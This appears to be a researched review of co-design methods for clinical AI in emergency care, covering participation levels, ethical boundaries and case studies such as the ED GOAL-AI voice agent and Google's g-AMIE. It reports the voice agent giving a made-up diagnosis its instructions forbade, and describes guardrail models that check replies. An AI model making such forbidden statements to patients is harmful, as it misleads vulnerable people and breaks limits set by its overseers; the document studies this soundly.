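# Co-designing AI with patients and clinicians in emergency and acute care: methods and effects on ethical boundaries

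## What co-design is, and what an ethical boundary is in a clinical AI system

In co-design, the people a product or service will affect share in deciding what it is for, how it works and what limits it has, rather than only commenting on a finished version. In a hospital, these people are patients, their families and the staff who treat them.

Researchers have begun to use co-design for clinical AI systems, such as programs that estimate a patient's risk, draft discharge instructions or question people in a waiting room. Many of the newer systems use large language models, which are AI models trained on text to produce language. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* (Rehman, Jarrett and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey of US emergency physicians that put institutional adoption of AI at 52%. These systems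 raise moral questions, such as whether a program may tell a patient how likely she is to die or keep a recording of a child's treatment. An ethical boundary is a limit that somebody sets, for moral reasons, on what a system may do, say, record or decide. Co-design lets patients and clinicians help set that limit, but it doesn't ensure that the software is built to follow it or continues to do so.

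### From Scandinavian workplaces to hospital wards

Most co-design methods come from participatory design, which began with workers and their trade unions in Scandinavia. *UTOPIA*, a history of the field, traces its roots to Norway in the early 1970s and includes hospital floors among the workplaces where researchers and staff worked on software together. The Nordic graphic workers' unions initiated the influential Utopia project in 1981, as Sjögren and Sundblad recount in *Co-operative Design*. Another early project, Florence, took nurses' daily routines, professional language and skills as its starting point, according to a Stanford University account. In *User Participation and Democracy*, Bjerknes and Bratteteig draw on this work to distinguish participation, in which users take part in development, from influence, in which they have power to make design decisions.

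Studies often use "participatory design" and "co-design" interchangeably. When researchers distinguish them, co-design usually lacks the explicit political aim of the older participatory design tradition, which is to challenge who holds power, and it focuses more on a particular product than on the organisation around it.

Health services have their own version, experience-based co-design. Bate and Robert developed it in 2006, and a project typically takes nine to twelve months, according to *Experience-based co-design (EBCD) with young people who offend*. The method starts from what happened to people and how it felt, and gives less weight to their general opinions. ihub's *About Experience-based Co-design*, a guide with examples from Scotland, lists six steps:

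1. A team sets up the project and wins the support of staff.
2. Researchers watch the service at work and interview staff and patients. They edit filmed patient interviews into a short "trigger film".
3. Staff and patients meet separately to discuss their experiences. Patients often mark the moments in their care that carried the strongest feelings.
4. Both groups watch the film together and agree on priorities.
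5. Small groups of patients and staff design changes for each priority.
6. A closing event reviews what the groups achieved.

Locock, Robert and colleagues (2014), in *Testing accelerated experience-based co-design*, tried a shorter version of the method in intensive care and lung cancer services at two English hospital trusts, with 96 clinical staff and 63 patients and relatives. They made the trigger film from a national archive of about 3,000 recordings instead of new local interviews, aiming to cut the cycle from twelve months to six. The groups produced 48 improvement activities, similar in kind to those of full-length projects, at nearly half the cost. A minority of local patients found the films more negative than their own experience, but the films still prompted discussion. This is useful for acute care, where current patients may be too ill to interview and projects may have to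 rely on recordings of earlier patients.

These projects changed services, which patients can see and react to, but AI is harder to grasp. Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design* that patients cannot see a trained model or walk through it, and that developers continuously make, in code, many of the decisions that shape it, without patients present.

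Patient and public involvement means that patients and the public help to carry out research rather than only being its subjects. It is broader than co-design, since a patient who improves the wording of a leaflet is involved but makes no decisions about the project. A patient advisor is a patient or family member with a standing role in a hospital or research team, rather than a one-time study participant. *Co-design with affect stories and applied ethics for health technologies* describes a close equivalent in a European project on an implant that monitors heart failure. Four "patient partners" met the researchers in Grenoble 18 times over 21 months and helped to frame the research questions. The researchers also interviewed 26 other patients, who were often less involved in managing their illness and less used to technology. Privacy and access to data mattered more to the partners than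 to the interviewees, so the team gave these topics less prominence than the partners alone would have. Advisors who know a project well are valuable, but their priorities can differ from those of the patients they represent.

### How much participants decide

Readers can infer little about who decided what from the word "co-design" on a paper. *Mapping definitions of co‐production and co‐design in health and social care* (Masterson, Areskoug Josefsson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 979 articles on co-design or the related practice of co-production, in which service users help deliver a service. Of these, 352 defined neither term. The review had already excluded another 107 publications that used the terms but involved no patients or citizens.

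*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) offers a better measure, a range of four modes. Designers *consult* people when they collect their preferences, for example by having patients rank three versions of a message. They *include* people when they invite them to debate options the designers drew up. They *collaborate* with people when participants create their own candidate designs. Participants *own* a project when they also shape its procedures and decide its outcome. Delgado and colleagues want each project to state why it needs participation, what participants can influence, who takes part and in what form, but they do not hold that every project should aim for ownership. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues place co-design at the end of this range where participants have the most power, which fairly describes the ideal.

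AI projects that report participatory methods usually fall well short of co-design. Delgado and colleagues applied their scheme to 80 research papers on such projects. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only 8 gave them a say in aspects of the model, such as its data features or classification threshold, and only 8 involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose. In 74 projects, the project leaders chose the participants.

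Most participatory AI projects engage stakeholders only once, but the share is lower than the 85% that Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues report, citing Delgado and colleagues. In the original paper, 85% (68 of 80) is the share of projects that elicited preferences or values, through surveys, interviews, role-play and similar methods. Yang and Delgado (2024) use the figure in the same sense in a summary with the same title as the paper. Of the 68 projects that elicited preferences or values, 57 engaged people only once, which is 84% of the 68 but 71% of all 80. Eighteen of the 80 papers described meeting the same participants more than once, so the share of one-time projects is between 71% and 78%.

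*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer and larger collection of 131 participatory AI projects, found participation most often in problem formulation (85 projects) and governance (72), stages seldom open to participants in the earlier sample. Selection probably explains much of the difference, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions. Mushkani also warns against reading the counts as estimates of how common participation is. As in the earlier sample, participants seldom worked on the model itself. In Mushkani's collection, they had a part in model training in 16 projects and in model development in 9.

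The everyday tools of co-design are simple. In interviews, people describe what happened to them and what they fear. In workshops, patients, clinicians and developers argue over priorities together. A storyboard shows a future situation in a row of pictures, so that people can object to a particular moment in it. A "design probe" is any sketch, storyboard or mock-up that researchers show people to draw out needs and objections. In a prototype test, people try an early version while the designers watch. These sessions can lead to small but substantive changes. When the Grenoble team showed its partners a storyboard for a video about the implant, the partners asked for "procedure" in place of "operation", which they found aggressive. The discussion also showed that some patients want every technical detail beforehand and others want as little as possible, so the team made two short videos and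 let viewers choose.

### Five kinds of boundary

The Grenoble researchers contrast "ethics by design", in which designers build predetermined principles into a system, with "ethics by co-design", in which the people concerned produce the norms. For clinical AI, those norms fall into five kinds. Rehman and colleagues, most of whom work in US departments of emergency medicine, propose rules of all five kinds for AI that deals directly with patients. Because their proposal comes from experts, it is a useful baseline for what clinicians would ask for without a co-design project.

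Some boundaries govern what a system may say. In Rehman and colleagues' scheme, the program must make clear that it is automated and label waiting times as estimates that can change. If a patient reports a worrying new symptom, a nurse should reassess the patient immediately, and the program should not offer its own reassurance.

Other ethical boundaries limit what an AI system may decide. Rehman and colleagues would bar AI from independently setting a patient's triage level (the order of urgency), final diagnosis or definitive treatment, and from discharging anyone who might be unstable. This leaves decision support, software that gives clinicians information, risk estimates or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. A stricter limit allows only information synthesis, which organises and highlights patient data without recommending what to do.

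A system must also sometimes *abstain or hand over* to a clinician. Abstaining means withholding an output when the system cannot give a reliable one, which the heart failure patients who worked with Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues asked for. Handing over depends on the patient's condition, not the quality of the prediction. Rehman and colleagues list unstable vital signs, altered mental status, psychiatric crisis and anaphylaxis among the conditions in which the program should stop responding and alert a clinician.

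Rules on what a system may *record* cover consent, access, how long the hospital keeps the data, and whether patients can delete it. Research has paid little attention to the people being recorded. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a paper on AI recording in paediatric emergency care, cites a review of AI scribes, which are programs that turn consultations into notes. Nearly all the studies in that review assessed technical validity, and few examined how people experience having their words transcribed.

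The last kind concerns how a system treats a *distressed person*. People in pain or acute anxiety take in information differently, and Rehman and colleagues want a member of staff available for anyone who cannot or will not use the program. The Grenoble partners gave the example of people newly diagnosed with heart failure who look up their disease and learn that half of patients die within five years. The partners complained repeatedly that such communication feeds anxiety, and they preferred to hear about ways of living better with the illness.

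### From a stated rule to a working one

Patients and clinicians might respond to this worry with the rule that a program that talks with people in an emergency department must "give no prognosis", meaning no forecast of how an illness will go. The group would still have to decide whether the rule covers "you will probably go home tonight", or a published survival figure that the patient asks for. The team would then have to put the rule into effect, which it could do in six places.

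The earliest boundary is set by the choice of task. A program that only collects symptoms through a fixed form cannot give a prognosis, so nobody needs to monitor it for that. It also loses whatever a conversation might have added. Rehman and colleagues accept that loss in many circumstances, and note that forms or nurse-led protocols may be safer than AI.

If the team wants the system to hold conversations, it will probably start from a general language model whose training data already contain a great deal of medicine, including survival statistics. A hospital cannot easily remove that knowledge. It can train the model further on example dialogues in which the model answers a question about the future with a brief acknowledgement and an offer to bring in a clinician. This makes the right reply more likely but does not guarantee it. Counts by Mushkani and by Delgado and colleagues both show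 that participants are seldom involved in this further training.

Written instructions, which the model receives before each conversation, are cheaper, and patient advisors can read them and suggest better wording. But instructions only influence a language model's output and don't guarantee that it will comply. Suppose fifty patients a day ask about the future, and the model keeps to the rule in 99 of every 100 such conversations. The department should then expect a boundary violation (the system doing something its stated limits forbid) about every two days.

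A second program can catch some of these by checking each draft reply and replacing any forecast with a fixed message before the patient sees it. If it caught nine violations in ten, one would get through about every twenty days. It might well catch fewer, because a veiled remark, such as advice to put one's affairs in order, could get past both the instructions and the check. A stricter check would block more of these remarks, but also more harmless replies, perhaps including "your doctor will talk with you about what to expect".

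The interface can support the rule or break it. A call button lets the patient put the question to a nurse. A risk score shown in red on a monitor visible from the patient's bed amounts to a prognosis, even if the program never states one.

Staff procedures have to cover the rest. Someone must answer the patient who asked, and someone must read the logs, count the violations and have the authority to switch the program off. Rehman and colleagues call for response-time targets, a log of every override, a documented "kill switch" and a fallback routine for when the system is down.

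Stating a rule and enforcing it are therefore separate tasks that need different evidence. A workshop record can establish that participants asked for a limit, but only tests or records of use, with a count of violations, can establish that the limit works. A request can also be lost long before anyone tests the limit. The Grenoble project's plan, written in 2020, restricted co-design to communication materials and left out the implant itself, and a funding deadline then kept the patients out of the final production phase. Rehman and colleagues have proposed giving community partners formal authority to have a deployed tool paused or withdrawn, which would involve patients in enforcement as well if adopted.

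### What acute care adds

Acute care, the urgent treatment of sudden or worsening illness or injury, makes both jobs harder because time is short. Rehman and colleagues acknowledge that emergency physicians cannot reasonably review everything a program generates, and they divide the checking among nurses, quality coordinators and doctors. A boundary that depends on human review is therefore weakest in the busiest hours. Patients and staff also usually meet as strangers, often with an incomplete medical record, so staff don't yet know how a patient takes bad news or what she would want kept private.

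Many patients also have impaired capacity: pain, drugs, shock or the illness itself limits their ability to understand and decide. Consent they give on arrival may mean little, and a proxy, such as a parent or other relative, may have to speak for them. A wrong discharge or an overlooked deterioration can kill, so there is reason to strictly limit what a program may decide alone. For the same reason, a limit can do harm if it leads the program to withhold a correct warning.

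## A voice agent that asks emergency patients about their values

Emergency doctors sometimes have only minutes to decide whether to put a dying patient on a ventilator, with no record of whether she would want it. A serious illness conversation, a structured talk about a seriously ill patient's values, goals and preferences for care, can provide that information beforehand. *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults* (Ouchi, Block and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that only 37% of seriously ill older adults have such a conversation with their physician, on average 33 days before death. About 75% of older adults visit an emergency department in their last six months.

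Researchers in Boston have therefore tried to hold these conversations around emergency visits, first with nurses and more recently with a voice agent called ED GOAL-AI. From the start, a written ethical boundary prohibited the agent from giving a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment advice, but it broke this rule in one of its first 23 conversations with patients.

### The nurse-led version and its trial

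Patients helped design the original nurse-led intervention, ED GOAL. Ouchi, George and Revette (2019), in *Empower Seriously Ill Older Adults to Formulate Their Goals for Medical Care*, refined a prototype with emergency clinicians and patient advisors at one urban teaching hospital, then tested whether patients found it acceptable.

In the version that went to trial, a trained research nurse talks with the patient once, for about 15 minutes, by video on a tablet. The nurse begins with a motivational interview, a counselling method that here draws out the patient's own reasons for planning future care. The nurse then leads the serious illness conversation, using wording that earlier studies had tested with patients. The team records the patient's answers in the medical record and, if the patient agrees, sends them to their usual doctor. The team also gives the patient a handout to help them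 raise the subject again and, where possible, books the appointment for that discussion.

Ouchi, Block and colleagues randomised 141 clinically stable patients with advanced illness from three Boston emergency departments, 70 to ED GOAL and 71 to usual care, in which patients were told they could sign a form naming someone to make decisions for them. The main outcome was how ready patients felt, a month later, to talk to their doctor about care near the end of life. ED GOAL had no detectable effect on readiness, which averaged 3.37 on a five-point scale in the ED GOAL group and 3.32 in the control group. After six months, however, the patients' own clinicians had documented the end-of-life values of 22 patients in the ED GOAL group (31.4%) and 9 in the control group (12.7%). This was one of many secondary outcomes, so another trial should try to replicate the result. But it measures what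 clinicians did, whereas readiness is the patient's own estimate. Many patients lowered their readiness score from 5 to 3 after the conversation made them realise that they had never really planned their care.

A senior nurse with a palliative care qualification reviewed every enrolment against a checklist and coached the nurses throughout the trial. Of the 70 patients, 53 (75.7%) felt completely "heard and understood" by the study clinicians, compared with 30 (42.9%) who felt that way about their primary physician.

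### What emergency staff wanted from AI

Few nurses have 15 minutes to spare for a conversation about a patient's values, which is the practical argument for trying software. In interviews lasting 30 to 60 minutes, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Efficiency and Empathy*, asked nine emergency physicians and two nurses how they hold these conversations now and where AI might help. The researchers recruited two people they could easily reach, then others whom participants suggested. Two of the eleven were researchers on the subject, so the group probably cared about these conversations more than most emergency staff do.

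Physicians said that problems begin well before the conversation with a patient or family. Notes on a patient's wishes may be in any of several places in the electronic record, and a search can return only "not addressed". One physician recalled phoning relatives, and even neighbours, ten times in the middle of the night to find someone who could speak for a patient. He also described being alone with a dying patient at three in the morning and wanting a panic button. Physicians also write up the conversation after their shift, often unpaid.

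Most of what the staff wanted from AI followed from this. They asked for a quick summary of everything a patient had already said about her wishes, with a note of what was missing. They wanted draft notes that gave the patient's reasons as well as her decision, and some wanted feedback on how they had handled the conversation. Some imagined a program that would listen to the conversation, with consent, and show suggested questions on a screen for the clinician to use or ignore.

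Five of the eleven worried that even this would make the conversation less human, and one doubted that AI could respond with empathy to a patient's emotions. Zhao and colleagues concluded that AI should stay at the edge of the clinician's attention, and that its role in the conversation may not be as an autonomous agent.

ED GOAL-AI is an autonomous agent that holds the conversation. Three researchers worked on both projects, and the paper on the agent cites an earlier version of the interview study as groundwork, so the team knew of the interviewees' reservations. The team has a reasonable defence, because the interviewees mostly had in mind a crisis in which a doctor must break bad news and get a decision within minutes, whereas the agent speaks with patients well enough to consent and asks nothing that needs an answer that day. But the doubt about empathy applies in both situations.

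### Who shaped the agent

The interviews included no patients or relatives, and they informed the agent only through consultation, the weakest of the four modes of participation that Delgado and colleagues distinguish. The other clinical influence came from within the team, where emergency physicians helped build and test ED GOAL-AI and clinical researchers checked its training material.

Patients influenced the agent indirectly, through earlier work. Its questions come from previous interventions, including ED GOAL, and from the Serious Illness Conversation Guide, a widely used script for clinicians. *Patient and clinician experience of a serious illness conversation guide in oncology* reports that patients on a national advisory panel and on a cancer hospital's patient and family council contributed to that guide. These patient advisors therefore had some say in the agent's words, but they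 had expected a doctor or nurse to speak them. The team does not report involving patients, relatives or advisors in deciding whether a machine should ask these questions, what it must never say, or what should happen if somebody starts to cry.

### How it works

*Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tablet-based system that runs several programs in sequence. One detects when the patient is speaking, and another turns the speech into text. A language model uses that text and the earlier conversation to write a reply, which a speech program reads aloud. The screen shows no face. Because the users would be older adults, the team slowed the voice by 10% and made the system wait longer during pauses. Everything runs locally, so that what people say about dying isn't sent to an outside company's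 servers.

The language model is Qwen2.5 7B, a freely available model that is small by current standards, with about seven billion adjustable weights. The team generated 500 synthetic conversations from transcripts of real ones and used them to train the model further. They trained it to ask the questions in order, acknowledge each answer before moving on, handle very short or rambling replies, and respond supportively to distress.

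The training method, QLoRA, freezes the original weights and adds small "adapters" beside them. For a layer with a 4,000 by 4,000 grid of weights, an adapter of rank 16, the size used here, adds two grids of 4,000 by 16, so training adjusts 128,000 numbers and leaves the original 16 million unchanged. This takes little computing power and works well for teaching a model a style of conversation. The model also keeps whatever it had already learned about diagnosing disease.

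The agent asks five questions:

1. What does a good day look like for the patient?
2. What does she understand about her medical problems?
3. What matters most to her about her future medical care?
4. Has she told the people closest to her what care she would accept if she became sicker?
5. What would be most important to her if time became short?

After each answer, the agent may ask for clarification up to twice. With every conversation, the model receives written instructions to act as a compassionate facilitator, make no statements about diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, and refer medical questions to clinicians.

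Two of the five questions can easily lead patients to ask about subjects the agent is forbidden to discuss. A patient asked what she understands about her illness may well ask whether she is right, and one who hears "if time becomes short" may ask whether it will. Doctors get the same follow-up questions but are allowed to answer them.

The ban therefore depends on the 500 training conversations and the instructions. The system that Rahman and colleagues describe has no separate program to check a reply before the patient hears it. In the study, the remaining safeguard was a research staff member in the room who could step in. A physician trained in these conversations was also available for anyone in distress.

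### What 55 patients thought of it

The team tried the agent with 55 patients in the emergency department of one large, well-resourced hospital, without a comparison group. Patients had to speak English and be able to consent, and staff approached them only with the treating clinician's permission. Their average age was 74, and 89% were White. Twenty qualified because of a serious illness such as metastatic cancer or heart failure. The other 35 qualified by being at least 70, so for most participants the conversation was probably less emotionally difficult than its name suggests.

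Forty-nine patients (89%) completed the conversation, taking four and a half minutes on average. Of the six who did not, one asked to stop and clinical staff interrupted another. The other four conversations ended because of technical failures: one hallucination (a false statement the model made up), two cases of the agent repeating a question, and one audio failure.

Patients rated the agent highly, and 52 of the 55 called it "completely respectful". Ease of conversation was rated lowest, with 36 patients giving it the top rating. The paper reports acceptability as 46 of 55 (84%) in its summary of the results but as over 90% in the text. The smaller figure may count only top ratings, but Rahman and colleagues do not explain the difference.

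Patients rated how well they felt heard and understood on a five-point scale, giving their doctors an average of 4.49 and the agent 4.25. The paper's abstract calls these ratings comparable because the difference was not statistically significant (p = .129), but a non-significant difference in a small sample does not show that two things are equal. If the p-value comes from an ordinary t-test, it implies a 95% confidence interval for the doctors' lead of about −0.07 to 0.55 points. The data are therefore consistent with the agent doing as well as doctors or half a point worse. To show equivalence, the team would have had to set in advance the largest gap that would not matter, then recruit enough patients for the whole interval to fall within that margin.

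The nurses in the earlier trial are perhaps a better standard for judging the agent. Patients felt heard by them considerably more often than by their own doctors, while the agent's average was slightly below the doctors'. The two studies had different patients and worded the question differently, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that the agent can replace the nurse.

The trial's finding on documentation also doesn't carry over to the agent, because the nurses' package included the motivational interview, the message to the doctor and the follow-up appointment, while the agent only asks the questions. Rahman and colleagues measured what patients thought of the conversation, but not whether it changed their care.

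### The false diagnosis

In one conversation, the agent made diagnostic statements to a patient, which its instructions explicitly prohibited. Smit Desai, a senior member of the team, told Northeastern Global News that the response was "not very nice" and that the researchers had to end the conversation (*This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care*, 2026). Rahman and colleagues argue that such an event is better understood as a boundary violation than as an ordinary performance error. That seems right, since a made-up diagnosis does a different kind of harm from a repeated question, even when both have the same technical cause.

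The team traced the technical failures to the handling of the key-value cache. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including the instructions at the start. To avoid repeating computation, the software stores intermediate results, called keys and values, in a cache. If it keeps the wrong ones or loses some, the model continues from a damaged version of the conversation. The paper doesn't specify what was damaged. An agent that has lost the record of asking a question might well ask it again, and one that has lost its instructions might well offer a diagnosis because it no longer receives the rule against doing so.

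All four technical failures occurred in the first 23 conversations. The team then changed how the software managed the cache, and saw no more in the remaining 32. Desai considers the problem solved, and there is some statistical support for this when the four failures are considered together. If failures had been equally likely throughout, the chance of all four falling in the first 23 of 55 conversations would be about 2.6%. This figure makes the evidence for the fix look somewhat stronger than it is, because the team presumably made the change in response to the failures, which puts the dividing line just after them. For the false diagnosis alone, there is almost no statistical support, because a single event had a 42% chance (23 in 55) of falling in the first group.

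Thirty-two clean conversations also leave room for a good many failures. Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and conversations are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in 32 is then (1 − *p*)³². Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.089.

So the true failure rate could be as high as about 9%, with one-sided 95% confidence. At that rate, a department that held ten such conversations a day would see nearly one failure daily. The actual rate may be far lower, but bringing the upper limit below 1% would take 299 conversations in a row without a failure.

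Co-design would probably not have prevented the false diagnosis. The instructions already contained the rule that patients and clinicians would most obviously have asked for, and no patient advisor would find a fault in a cache. Engineers could have looked for the fault by running hundreds of scripted conversations before the first patient used the system. A co-design group might still have limited the harm. If its members had known that written instructions can fail, they could have insisted on a second check of every reply, or on prerecorded questions with no language model. But the project would have had to ask them about the system's architecture, which projects seldom do.

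### "I completely understand"

The other failure occurred in several early conversations, when seriously ill patients became tearful. The agent broke no rule, but it answered with phrases such as "I completely understand". Clinicians learn to avoid this because nobody can claim to share what a dying person is going through. They learn to acknowledge the feeling with something like "I can only imagine" instead. Research staff in the room noticed the problem.

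This looks like the kind of error co-design could catch. A palliative care nurse would object to the phrase immediately, and a patient advisor who listened to a prototype might too. Clinical researchers had already checked the 500 training conversations, which were supposed to teach supportive replies, but the phrase still reached patients. Either it was in the examples and nobody objected, or the model produced it even though it wasn't there. Reading the examples is evidently not enough, so someone also has to hear the agent respond to a person who is upset.

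Better wording would not remove a further technical obstacle, which is that the language model in ED GOAL-AI receives only a transcript. The agent cannot detect tears or a breaking voice, so it can recognise distress only when the patient puts it into words. If patients asked for a system that notices when they cry, the designers would have to add software that infers emotion from sound or video. Zhao and colleagues advise against AI that scores or classifies patients' emotions in these conversations, since people may feel judged and trust the exchange less, but nobody has asked patients whether they agree.

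The clinical norm may not transfer to a voice agent. "I can only imagine" is honest from a nurse, but a program that says it is making another doubtful claim. Patients might prefer the agent to stay silent for a while, ask whether they want to stop, or call someone. Perhaps some wouldn't mind the original phrase, given that 52 of 55 found the agent completely respectful. How a machine should respond is much less settled than how a clinician should, so patients' views would add something that the team's expertise could not.

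### A separate check on every reply

Google's g-AMIE has a stronger mechanism. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system interviews patients by text about their symptoms and leaves all individual medical advice to a physician who reviews the case afterwards. Its central rule, which is close to ED GOAL-AI's, is that the program must not give the patient a diagnosis or recommend any treatment, test or other step tailored to them. g-AMIE is not an acute care system, and the study used actors playing patients in 60 written scenarios.

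One model conducts the interview under instructions to follow this rule. Vedadi and colleagues thought instructions alone were not enough, partly because worried patients press for answers and a model trained to be helpful may give them. A second model, the guardrail agent, therefore checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice. It makes at most three attempts so that the patient isn't kept waiting.

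To build and test this check, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier dialogues. They agreed on 80% of them, which shows that "individual medical advice" is vague even with a written definition. The researchers then used the ratings of the two students who agreed most, and the guardrail model matched those in 96% of turns. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 41% of consultations with 13 turns, the average in these dialogues, would contain at least one misjudged turn. Many errors would be harmless, such as blocking an innocent remark, and the first model's instructions should prevent most medical advice in the first place.

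In the study, an independent physician judged that g-AMIE gave no individual advice in 90.0% of its consultations. The figure was 91.7% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same rule, and 71.7% for primary care physicians. None of g-AMIE's consultations "definitely" contained advice, compared with 5% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 15% for the physicians. In one borderline case, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of his blood pressure. When another patient asked whether it could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss possibilities.

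These results are good, but only one person rated each consultation. The clinicians also had no training in withholding advice and are used to giving it, so outperforming them is a modest achievement. Zero definite violations in 60 consultations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, by the same calculation as for the 32 conversations above.

The two studies don't show that g-AMIE follows its rule better than ED GOAL-AI does. The Google team had every transcript rated for advice, while the Boston team reported only what staff observed and what ended conversations, so it may have missed milder breaches. The Boston study, unlike Google's, also involved real patients. It is clearer that a second check can still work when the first model ignores or loses its instructions. But a second check takes computing power and time, and Rahman and colleagues already found that the limits of their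 local hardware made the conversation less natural.

Ten outpatient physicians helped design g-AMIE's "clinician cockpit", the screen on which a physician reviews each case. In one-hour video calls, they answered questions about how they make decisions, then spent 20 minutes sketching their ideal screen and explained it. All of them wanted the standard four-part clinical note and the full transcript, and they also wanted to edit the AI's text. The final screen has all three features. No patients took part, and the physicians did not choose the boundary. The researchers derived it from the regulation of medical practice, and they began the exercise by telling participants that the AI would work out a diagnosis and ask for their approval.

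The design sessions left a gap in the screen, which let the reviewing physician only message the patient or request a follow-up consultation. When Vedadi and colleagues later interviewed seven physicians who had used it, the physicians asked for more options, including calling the patient directly, ordering tests and sending an ambulance. Those would be the first things needed in an emergency department. People sketching a tool in 20 minutes evidently think of different things from people who have worked through real cases with it, which is a reason to bring participants back after a trial.

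The physicians' review was also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. They approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios, but independent raters thought the physicians had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. In 21.7%, the physician's changes made the diagnosis worse.

### Co-design as the next step

Rahman and colleagues conclude that co-design with patients, patient advisors and clinicians is essential for setting ethical and emotional boundaries and for deciding where such a system fits into clinical work. They also want the system trained on more real conversations and on established methods for responding to emotion. They propose co-design in response to the agent's failures, and no patients had a say in its limits before patients began talking with it.

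The team had apparently published no follow-up study by early December 2026. Desai, Zhao and Rahman write on an undated project page, *AI workflows for serious illness conversations in ED*, that they are refining the system with clinicians to establish its boundaries. Zhao and colleagues also plan participatory design with emergency staff. Neither plan mentions patients or patient advisors.

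## Heart failure patients design a tool for emergency discharge decisions

Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues (published August 2026) ran a pilot workshop for a European project on predicting cardiovascular risk. Unlike the Boston patients, the eleven people with heart failure who took part could shape an AI tool while its developers were still working on it. The tool is meant to help decide whether someone who comes to the emergency department with heart problems can safely go home.

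In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. In an acute episode, fluid often builds up in the lungs and leaves the patient short of breath. *Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation of a Machine Learning-Based Acute Heart Failure Risk Stratification Tool* (2022) reports over a million US emergency visits a year for acute heart failure, 80% of which end in admission. Doctors admit many low-risk patients and send some higher-risk patients home, and complications are common among patients sent home.

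Developers have mostly built tools for the doctor who makes this decision. STRATIFY, a US model, identifies patients at low risk of a serious event in the next 30 days. Its team consulted patients and caregivers in small groups, but only about how to introduce the existing model, according to *Study protocol for the design, implementation, and evaluation of the STRATIFY clinical decision support tool* (2025). DataTools4Heart, a European project, is developing a similar score. SRDC, a Turkish software company in the project, describes it as a tool for emergency clinicians. DataTools4Heart shares several partners with the pilot and is probably the project behind it.

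### From reacting to designing

The participants first took an online course and attended a webinar on AI. They then met for five facilitated sessions over two days. The sessions followed FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare. Its six principles are fairness, universality (working across hospitals and countries), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The researchers built hands-on activities around the principles that apply at the design stage. For robustness, for example, participants could discuss what the tool should do if a blood result is missing, which requires no technical knowledge. In the last activity, participants designed their ideal tool.

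At first the patients expected to comment on a tool that others had already made, as patients usually do in research. Once they felt free to design, they questioned whom the tool was for. A patient asked whether a risk score is clear can request larger type or simpler words, but is unlikely to say that the score should go to somebody else. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues conclude that patients need preparation in co-design methods, so a course on AI alone is probably not enough.

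The participants worked in two groups, which arrived at nearly the same design. In Delgado and colleagues' terms, this was collaboration rather than ownership, because the project team decided what to build.

### A tool for patients that considers the whole person

Both groups turned a tool for clinicians into one for patients. This mostly loosens the limit on what the system may say. A doctor who sees a risk score can put it in context or ignore it before speaking to the patient. If the patient sees it directly, the software has to supply the context. Developers would need to write messages that a breathless, frightened person can understand, and test them with people in that state. They would also need a procedure for when the tool reports a high risk and the doctor still wants to send the patient home.

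Researchers have some experience showing such predictions to patients. *Testing a Novel Design Framework for Patient-Facing Machine Learning–Based Predictions* (Reading Turchioe, Bang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype smartphone app the team designed for people with implanted heart devices. The app shows a model's prediction of whether their heart failure is getting worse, and the team tested versions for a significant, a moderate, and little or no change in risk. However, an app user at home has time to read the result twice and phone a nurse, which a patient on a trolley in an emergency department may not.

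Participants also wanted the tool to consider the whole person, not just acute clinical variables such as blood pressure and oxygen level. That could include whether a patient lives alone or can manage their medicines. This request has a medical basis, since *Physicians' Perceptions of Clinical Decision Support to Treat Patients With Heart Failure in the ED* (2023) notes that disparities in employment, education and disability seem to affect people with heart failure disproportionately. But it also widens what the system may record, so the hospital's rules on access and storage would have to cover these details too.

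A model can learn how living alone affects risk only from past patients whose hospitals recorded both whether they lived alone and what happened to them. In a project like DataTools4Heart, eight hospitals working in seven languages would need to have recorded this in compatible form. Software that extracts facts from doctors' free-text notes might recover some of the information. Otherwise, the hospitals would have to collect it from new patients before retraining the model. Displaying home circumstances beside the prediction would be quicker, but the predicted risk would then leave out information the participants wanted it to include.

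### Risk in words, with a next step

The groups wanted the tool to describe risk in words and tell the patient what to do next, instead of giving a number. Some developers would dispute this further limit on what the system may say. For example, *Standard-of-care vs. machine learning-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients* (2026) defends probabilities as a way to convey uncertainty.

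The model would still calculate a number, and the developer would have to choose the thresholds at which the wording changes. Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of a serious event soon after going home. Let *L* be the harm of discharging someone who then has such an event, and *C* the harm of admitting someone who would have been fine. If admission prevents the harm, discharge is better when

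*pL* < (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* < *C*/(*C* + *L*).

The risk threshold for admission is 5% (1/20) if people judge a bad discharge to be 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary admission, and 2% if they judge it 49 times as harmful. With the same model and test results, a patient with a 3% risk would get "you can probably go home" under the first threshold and "you should stay" under the second. Patients who ask for their result in words therefore have good reason to ask for a say in the threshold too.

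The REVEAL-HF trial offers some support for adding a next step. An alert in the health record showed doctors each patient's risk of dying within a year, but it changed neither the doctors' decisions nor patients' outcomes. According to *Physicians' Perceptions*, the trial's researchers blamed the lack of specific recommendations. That explanation is plausible, but the alert was for doctors, and patients may respond differently.

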